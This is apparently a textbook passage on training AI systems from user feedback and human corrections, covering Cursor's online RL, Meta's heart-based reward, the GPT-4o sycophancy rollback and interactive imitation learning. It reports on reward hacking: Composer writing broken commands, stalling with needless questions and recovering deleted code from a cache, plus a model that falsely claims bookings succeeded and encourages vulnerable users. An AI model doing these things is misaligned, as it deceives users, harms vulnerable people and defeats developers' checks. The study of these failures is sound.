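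A policy trained by behaviour cloning reaches its lowest loss by choosing what the people in the recordings chose, so the loss counts even a better choice as an error. A policy trained on users' reactions can try something nobody recorded and keep doing it if users respond well. But this training reinforces whatever users respond well to, so the policy will learn to flatter if users reward flattery, and to make false claims if users don't notice them.

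### When to show a suggestion

Cursor is a code editor now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If Tab displays the prediction, she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the feature on acceptances and rejections. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

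Often the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and any suggestion would distract her. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this with a separate filter. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make no suggestion in such cases.

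Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can set these rewards:

- +0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion;
- −0.25 if the user rejects it;
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is above zero only when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15 and one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15, so the model does best by showing the first and withholding the second. For any other threshold t, the rewards are 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

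The model does not need to be given the value of p. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour at random, then makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. The calculation is only correct for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours.

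The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This suggests that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Cursor didn't publish the accept rates, but suppose the old one was 30%. Of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, users would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487. The benefit would be about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions.

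Recordings of programmers at work show what people typed but not which suggestions would have annoyed them. But the figures come from Cursor itself, which published no comparison with a model cloned from the same data, such as one that copied the accepted suggestions. The reward also reflects only the programmer's immediate reaction. In the simplified version, a suggestion that she accepts and deletes a minute later earns the same 0.75 as one she keeps.

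### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor's other system, Composer, is a coding agent. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks, but the person who gives the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the agent on real users instead. Each cycle has four steps:

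1. People use the current version, and Cursor records how they respond to its work.
2. The company converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data come from the version being trained. According to Jackson and colleagues, the reward is so noisy that progress requires large batches even with fresh data. Older data would make training harder still and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

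Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users at the same time. Edits by the agent that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These are again the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. If they are relative changes, a rate of 10 dissatisfied messages per 100 would fall to about 9.7. Cursor didn't compare this training with cloning on the same data either. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the edits that users kept would have tested whether the rewards added anything.

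Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to write broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The agent has to write a command in a fixed format to use a tool, and Cursor originally discarded every example in which the command was invalid, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. Trying then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken command earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples.

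In the other exploit, the agent asked the user clarifying questions to avoid being penalised for risky edits, since part of the reward depended on its edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. When monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits had begun to drop steeply, the developers changed the reward until the share stabilised.

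Tab and Composer both received a reward of zero for doing nothing. That is about right for Tab, because the programmer carries on typing when it makes no suggestion. It worked badly for Composer, because a programmer who has asked for a change still needs it after the agent puts it off.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when training uses real users instead of simulated tasks. A benchmark records a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each exploit works like a bug report. They add that the reward has to capture what users want. The clarifying questions show how much depends on this condition, since the reward encouraged the problem and the developers discovered it through monitoring. Programmers tend to find out soon when their code doesn't work, but people who ask a chatbot for advice may never learn that it was bad.

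### Training for approval

Meta ran a large live test of training a chatbot to win users' approval. Users can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and Han, Chen and colleagues used these hearts as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The link was weaker for thumbs-up ratings. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would.

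They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
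| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 10 hearts per 10,000 replies to about 13. The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The goodbyes arose because people often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this correlation, although a goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its goodbye at every turn. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so it did little to prevent replies that were pleasant but wrong.

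OpenAI had a more serious failure with ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

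The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, such ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. This early assessment did not come from an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

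Before release, the update had scored well on the standard evaluations, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it gave more weight to the users' positive reactions.

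In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

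In another scenario, users discussed harmful plans with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to encouragement, while the rest preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The conversations contained information about the user, so the model could treat the two groups differently, which earned the highest total reward. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

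Williams and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected such problems and used language models to supply all the ratings. They acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. The results therefore don't measure how often such problems occur in real products, but they show that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a small group.

### Why praise is not an ordinary reward

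Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average, however well the learner has been doing. The song in the prosthesis game met this condition because a given mistake got the same score in the first round as in the last. A human judge may score the same mistake differently depending on the learner's earlier performance.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns from a person who praises or scolds the system as it acts. It treats the feedback as a rating of the action in that state, trains a model to predict the rating of every action, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER assumes the feedback depends only on the action, not on the learner's current policy.

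MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous praise). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, it was bad (the dog walked straight across the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

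The first step of that last run was therefore the same for everyone. People gave it an average of +9.8 if they had previously seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an alright one, and −10.8 if they had seen a good one. They were reacting to whether the dog had improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner would normally do. AWAC used the same quantity to weight actions in the prosthesis game. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, 0 for one that usually takes the detour, and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. The experiment only partly fits this proposal. People scolded the dog that had merely failed to improve, although its advantage was zero, and the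 ratings for alright and good dogs did not differ significantly.

The idea leads to a different algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which changes the policy's parameters θ after each piece of feedback f by

Δθ = α f ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the step, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Even faint praise makes the action more probable, and any criticism makes it less probable. If trainers praise an action less once the learner has mastered it, COACH changes the policy less.

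Under TAMER, fading praise can undo what the learner has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. This could happen if TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and a new reward of 1 lowered the prediction for staying to 2, making moving look better.

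The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each with COACH, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies COACH supported, so the comparison may not hold for ordinary users.

Treating praise as a reward to accumulate over time can also encourage mistakes. If a trainer praises a dog whenever it returns to the path, the dog can collect more praise by repeatedly leaving and returning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central theoretical contribution of this research as the recognition that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. It also lists an earlier alternative, Advise, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is right.

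Users' ratings of a product may partly reflect what they have come to expect. An answer that users gave a heart last year might get no reaction now, even if it is just as good. A reward model trained on old ratings would not reflect this change in expectations. Fewer ratings could also mean that people have lost interest in giving them. Asking users to compare two answers avoids part of the problem, because they judge both by the same expectations.

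### Making rewards harder to exploit

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the customer couldn't. In the usual training, a simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In hindsight simulation, a language model simulated what happened next before the customer gave a rating. For example, a customer who had bought a television for its 8K screen might first learn that it didn't have one.

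With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell, because the chatbot learned to exaggerate. In a study with 200 people, two versions of the same Llama model, trained by the same method, differed only in the timing of the simulated feedback they had learned from:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
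| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit was −1 if the person bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. The two chatbots seemed equally good before people learned the outcome, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one to use.

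This works well when a program can simulate a clear outcome, such as whether a television has a certain screen. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. Real outcomes take longer to arrive and are harder to trace to one answer. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether someone keeps using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. Continued use is also an imperfect goal, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them.

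Developers can also combine approval with other rewards. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the increase in hearts that a weight of 0.3 did, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness and without the repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues found the right balance by trying several weights. They suggest it might be better to reward hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer in a weighted mix, but a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. Adding a reward also changes the influence of all the existing ones, as happened with GPT-4o, so developers need to test the whole mixture again.

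A further safeguard limits how far the policy can move from an earlier model. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward, usually β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the old model, but the factor is the same for a reward that users would endorse and an equal reward from an exploit.

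Such a penalty is also weak against rare behaviour. Meta used one in all its runs, and the goodbyes still increased. Raising the share of replies that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017 per reply. By comparison, the narrow student in the maths example had a divergence of 0.44 from its teacher on a single word. If a policy behaves badly with only 2% of users, as in the simulations of Williams and colleagues, averaging over all users reduces the divergence from that change to a fiftieth of its size.

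Tests before release can catch problems that the reward misses, but only if someone thinks to test for them. After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good. The simulations suggest that general benchmarks won't be enough to catch harm that affects few users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the conversations used for training, because the model learns from them which users to target.

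Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but it backfired in the booking scenario. The model stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

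When developers have already found a fault, they can correct it more precisely than by changing the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens in which one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. The developers insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's token probabilities. They then train the model to produce the new probabilities without the hint. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint.

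The same model also found exploits when no humans judged its work. In some training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it, using automatic tests to check the result. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring.

### Learning from what users write next

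Developers can't tell from a heart or a thumbs-down what the user liked or disliked, but follow-up messages often explain it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues analysed over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% of users' messages repeated or refined a request and contained feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

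Their method has a language model use the user's message to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer. Training with DPO then teaches the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. A summary of each user's past preferences helps the model adapt to that person. A language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time when training used rewrites based on the feedback, and 46.3% when it used fresh answers written without the feedback.

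However, much of this feedback is useless or harmful for training. People change their minds, misunderstand the answer or ask for something unsafe. In the tests based on real users, the method improved the model by only 2.5 points without a filter, but by 23.4 points when a reward model removed the poor examples. This filter reintroduces a learned judge of quality and its weaknesses.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. It also found that a strong model's rewrites based on the feedback were not necessarily better than answers it wrote from scratch.

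In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Benchmarks that use such judges may therefore underestimate how much feedback helps.

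The scoring method weakens this evidence. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if the revision did what the feedback asked, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view. A program made this judgement, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations. They agreed with it strongly when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and the results there were similar. Both experiments tested single revisions, so they don't show that a model trained on such feedback would do better on new questions.

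Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues do without a judge or a rewrite. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), they calculate how the user's next message would have changed the model's answer. For every token, the score is

ln π(token | conversation, next message) − ln π(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in the model's input, the words after "Yes" become less likely, so they receive negative scores. If the next message is about something else, the scores are close to zero, which makes the method fairly robust to irrelevant replies. But the method doesn't separate good requests from bad ones, and the researchers warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

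Researchers trained several models on about 14,000 logged conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

They also fine-tuned the same model on the chatbot answers in those conversations, which is ordinary behaviour cloning. Its score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on the preference test, and from 58.1% to 51.2% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Cloning has no reward to exploit, so it wouldn't teach a model to say goodbye more often than in the recordings, or to write broken commands that aren't in them. But it copies every answer, including the bad ones, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations.

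That comparison used the same conversations for both methods, but it put cloning at a disadvantage because some of the answers came from older and weaker models. A careful developer would copy only the good answers. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on only the preferred answers from their pairs. That model still did worse than one trained on the full pairs, which also contain the answers to avoid.

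## What corrections cost

Unlike a heart or a rejected suggestion, a correction that shows the right action takes up somebody's time, and the seconds spent at the controls may be the smallest part of it. Suppose an operator is teaching a robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag. A corrected run can consume:

- the operator's actions while she has control;
- watching time, because she has to follow the whole run to know when to step in;
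- switching time, if she has to stop other work, reach the controls and work out what the robot is doing;
- resets, which here means putting the bottle and the bag back before the next run;
- retraining, during which she waits or goes away and has to come back;
- damage, or the effort of preventing it, because an unfinished policy is moving real hardware.

Demonstrations also require actions and resets, but none of the other items on the list. Resets can require a second person. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), one person operated the robot during demonstrations while another reset the scene and the robot. Most comparisons of corrections and demonstrations, and the main theory of what corrections are worth, count only the first item on the list.

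### A price for each label

Li and Zhang, who price a requested label at C recorded pairs, count the budget in labelled states because no method can beat cloning in general when it is counted in trajectories. Their algorithm, STAGGER (short for State-wise DAgger), asks for only one label per run:

1. The current policy does a complete run.
2. The program picks one state from that run at random, and the expert supplies the right action for it.
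3. The program adds the logarithmic loss on this label to each candidate policy's total, and gives candidates with a low total more weight in the next policy.

N rounds of training produce N policies. At the start of each run, the program picks one at random and uses it until the run ends.

Asking the expert for only one label per run often loses little information, because neighbouring states tend to be nearly identical, and it lets the policy improve before the expert is asked again. If the expert labelled all H states of a run, every label would be for a state visited by the same outdated policy.

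The guarantee assumes that the expert is deterministic and realizable. With B candidate policies, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ μH [ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)] / N

This is DAgger's bound μHε′ with a value filled in for ε′, the learner's error rate on its own states. With a million candidates, 2,000 labels and δ = 0.05, that error rate is at most about 1%.

To compare this with cloning, spend the same money on recordings. N requested labels cost as much as CN recorded pairs, which make up CN/H demonstrations. Cloning's bound for n demonstrations is R ln B / n, leaving out constants, where R is the largest total reward (or penalty) of a run. The two bounds are therefore

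- μH ln B / N for STAGGER;
- RH ln B / (CN) for cloning.

H, ln B and N cancel, so STAGGER has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning when C is less than R/μ, that is, when a requested label costs less than R/μ times as much as a recorded one.

Take R = 1,000 and μ = 20, which puts the break-even price at 50. Let the horizon be 1,000 steps, the number of candidates a million, and the budget 100,000 recorded pairs:

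| Method | What the budget buys | Bound on the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 100 demonstrations | 138 |
| STAGGER at C = 10 | 10,000 labels | 28 |
| STAGGER at C = 100 | 1,000 labels | 276 |

These are upper bounds, and either method may do far better than its bound, so a project with a price of 60 shouldn't rule out interaction on this basis. The formula is more useful for showing what affects the break-even price. If one mistake can ruin an entire run, μ equals R and the break-even price falls to 1. In that case interaction has no advantage in the guarantee at any price, because Li and Zhang assume that a requested label costs at least as much as a recorded one.

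### Four simulated robots

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four standard simulated robots that learn to walk or run: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. The experts were trained networks, and the learners had the same architecture. When a live label counted the same as a recorded one (C = 1), STAGGER did better than cloning and varied less between repetitions. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. Li and Zhang suggest that interaction is still worthwhile on Walker when a live label counts as three recorded ones (C = 3).

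Part of this advantage may come from variety. Li and Zhang gave the cloned policy the expert's recordings one state at a time, in order, and a full run has 1,000 states. In one comparison, on Ant and Hopper, the budget was 400 labels, so the cloned policy was trained on less than half of one run, while STAGGER's labels came from 400 different runs. Cloning from one state in each of 400 expert runs would have separated the benefit of variety from the benefit of using the learner's own states. The trends were similar with budgets of 2,000 to 4,000 labels, but those still cover only two to four expert runs.

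The analysis also leaves out the time needed for the learner's runs. For HalfCheetah, 1,200 labels required 1,200 complete runs, with a policy update after each one. A physical robot acting five times a second would need about 67 hours for the runs alone.

Labelling every state in a run would save most of that robot time, but it wasted labels. A version of the algorithm that did this performed much worse than STAGGER on Ant and HalfCheetah, because the early policies got stuck in useless situations until the run ended. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker because a fall ends the run. Li and Zhang suggest a compromise, such as labelling 50 states per run.

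### Recordings first, questions later

STAGGER starts with no knowledge of the task, so its first policies are poor. WARM-STAGGER starts from recordings. It discards every candidate policy that contradicts a recorded action, then runs STAGGER on those that remain. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two that the recordings and the questions would give separately. (When candidates share parameters across steps, the part that comes from the recordings can be weaker by a factor of up to H, though Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this.)

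Combining the two sources can also work far better than using either alone. Li and Zhang construct a task that resembles driving along the edge of a cliff. Any mistake at the edge sends the car over. Occasionally the car drifts onto a safe slope, from which the expert steers back to the edge. A mistake on the slope takes the car to a rest area, and a driver who doesn't know the way out is stuck there until the run ends. Every place on the edge and the slope has its own correct action, which the learner can't guess from the correct actions at other places.

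Cloning learns how to drive along the edge, but the expert never makes a mistake on the slope, so no recording shows the way out of the rest area. To avoid the rest area, the cloned policy needs recordings of almost every place on the slope. STAGGER could learn the way out from a single label, but its early policies go over the cliff before they reach the rest area. WARM-STAGGER first learns from recordings to drive along the edge, then reaches the rest area by mistake and queries the expert for a label there.

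If the task has S states, WARM-STAGGER can match the expert at a total cost that grows with S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cloning can still fail at a cost proportional to HS, and STAGGER at a cost proportional to HSC. In a simulated version with 200 places on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER needed enough recordings to stay on the edge. With 800 recorded pairs, it learned much faster than either method alone, but with 200 it first had to learn more of the edge by asking the expert.

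The gains were smaller on the four simulated robots. Li and Zhang tried three mixtures, using an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels for recordings. At C = 1, the mixtures did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, a well-chosen mixture did better than either pure method on all four tasks. But the comparison favours the mixtures, because Li and Zhang tried only one version of each pure method.

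### When to call a person

In these experiments the program queried the expert about a random state. A more selective program can query only the states where the policy is likely to be wrong, which also means the expert doesn't have to keep watching. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold. In their algorithm, SafeDAgger, the expert drives whenever this network predicts a difference above the threshold, and only those states are added to the training data. They set the threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe.

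In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger collected 70,000 labels over three rounds, after which its policy drove the test tracks perfectly. DAgger improved more slowly. It visited up to 390,000 states per round, or 1.17 million in total, about 17 times the number SafeDAgger labelled. However, Zhang and Cho trained it on a random sample the same size as SafeDAgger's data, and the expert could have labelled that sample alone. The comparison therefore shows only that the policy learned more from 70,000 selected labels than from 70,000 random ones.

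The expert in that test was a program, which can take over for a fraction of a second at no cost. A person can't. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on a supervisor in units of the time that one action takes:

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of actions)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions, and every takeover involves two switches. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If L is 30, the totals are 620 and 140 for the same 20 labels, or 31 and 7 per label. Longer takeovers can therefore move a project from one side of the break-even point to the other. Li and Zhang's analysis leaves this out because it accounts for every label separately.

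LazyDAgger starts a takeover by the same rule as SafeDAgger but ends it later. While the supervisor is acting, the program compares her actions with those the policy would have chosen and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. LazyDAgger also adds noise to her actions so that the data cover more situations.

On HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. It saves time on HalfCheetah however short a switch is, but its takeovers can require more actions, so it saves time on Walker only if a switch takes longer than 4.3 actions, and on Ant only if longer than 7.6. The supervisor in these simulations was again a program, and nobody measured how long a person takes to switch.

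Hoque and colleagues used a human supervisor when they tested a real robot on smoothing, aligning and folding a cloth. The policy was no longer learning, so the test compares only the rules for calling and dismissing the supervisor. SafeDAgger's rule led to 2 successes in 10 trials, with 53 switches of control and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger's led to 8 successes, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the policy needed help but didn't call for it. LazyDAgger also assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for help, which is fine for folding cloth but not for a car in traffic.

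Predicted disagreement is an imperfect trigger because a large difference between two actions may be harmless and a small one may ruin the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses two other signals, novelty and risk, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues. The program treats a situation as novel when several networks trained on the same task propose different actions, and as risky when it estimates a low probability of completing the task. Developers set the thresholds to produce a rate of interventions they can sustain. The method depends on the accuracy of both estimates, and a rate fixed in advance doesn't fall as the policy improves.

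Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a trigger based on disagreement between networks can both miss hazards and raise false alarms. In a driving simulator, it gave no warning when the car in front turned suddenly, but triggered a request for help on a bend that the policy could already handle.

Their own method, AIM, uses the expert's earlier corrections to learn when to ask for help. It trains a network to score the expert's actions −1, and to score the policy's action in the same state +1 if the two clearly differ. Training also passes high scores back to earlier states, so the program can ask before a mistake happens. As the policy comes to agree with the expert, the scores fall and the program asks less often.

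Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time, counting steps in which the expert only watched:

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps the expert controlled | Total steps | Success in new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Program | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Program | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

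The expert succeeded 84% of the time. ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many labels as HG-DAgger but did no better, so its labels were probably less informative. AIM avoided this problem, but its expert was a neural network that responded instantly and was assumed to be correct. AIM also needs an expert to watch the first one or two runs, and Cai and colleagues didn't test it with people or include a penalty for switching.

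A more principled rule would call the expert only when the policy's action would lose more than a certain amount of value. *How To Guide Your Learner* derives such a rule and bounds the resulting cost at

pH + qεH²

where p is the permitted loss per step, q is the share of steps that exceed it, and ε is the policy's error rate on the data it trained on. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, a permitted loss of zero means that q can be 1, and the bound is 100. If allowing a loss of 0.05 reduced q to 0.02, the bound would fall to 5 + 2 = 7. Ignoring many small mistakes can therefore be better than correcting them all. But the program has to know the expert's action, and what it is worth, before deciding whether to call. Another program can supply that, but a person who is busy elsewhere can't.

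Imitating the timing of human supervisors' interventions is also difficult. In *Q-OIL*, a rule based on the robot's recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the robot's current action. But more than four in five of the progress rule's alarms came when the person was not intervening.

Developers can also get by with fewer corrections if the robot learns more from each one. The Q-OIL algorithm uses reinforcement learning and adds a bonus to the reward for every step a person controls, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. The bonus must not spread to the steps before the takeover, or the robot would learn to value the situations that made someone intervene. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other estimates future reward without it.

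In putting a bottle into a bag, Q-OIL completed 50% of test runs after 17 takeovers, while a similar method without the bonus completed none after 36. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL reached a 70% success rate with a person in control for 10.7% of the training steps. The other method reached 30% with a person in control for 23.8% of the steps. The step percentages include only the time a person was in control. On the bottle task, somebody also had to watch for trouble and put the bottle and bag back by hand after every run.

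### Counting human minutes

Few studies have timed both corrections and demonstrations with watching and resets included. One exception is a rough estimate by Zhu and colleagues that, for robot hands, a corrected run took almost twice as much work as a demonstration. If the runs were equally long and the operator had control for a quarter of each corrected run, a corrective label took almost eight times as much work as one from a demonstration. That would be well below the break-even ratio of 50 in the example above, but nobody has measured R/μ for those tasks.

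Other studies time parts of the process, and they suggest that the correction itself often takes up little of the total time. In *ASkDAgger* (2025), approving the robot's planned action took about 37 seconds and supplying a different one took about 40. Both figures include overheads such as resetting the scene, computing the plan and waiting for the robot to move. A trigger that replaces a correction with an approval therefore saves only about three seconds, and larger savings have to come from reducing the overheads.

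Usable demonstrations can be slow to collect even when a person is called only after a failure. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator helped only when a simulated copy of the robot's workspace detected a failure, and didn't have to supervise or reset anything during training. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, but only 10 of 230 attempts to demonstrate the whole movement met the criteria. Collecting those 10 took 35 minutes, or three and a half minutes per usable demonstration. Demonstrating only part of the movement took less time, and training on either kind worked well. The figures come from one operator in one session.

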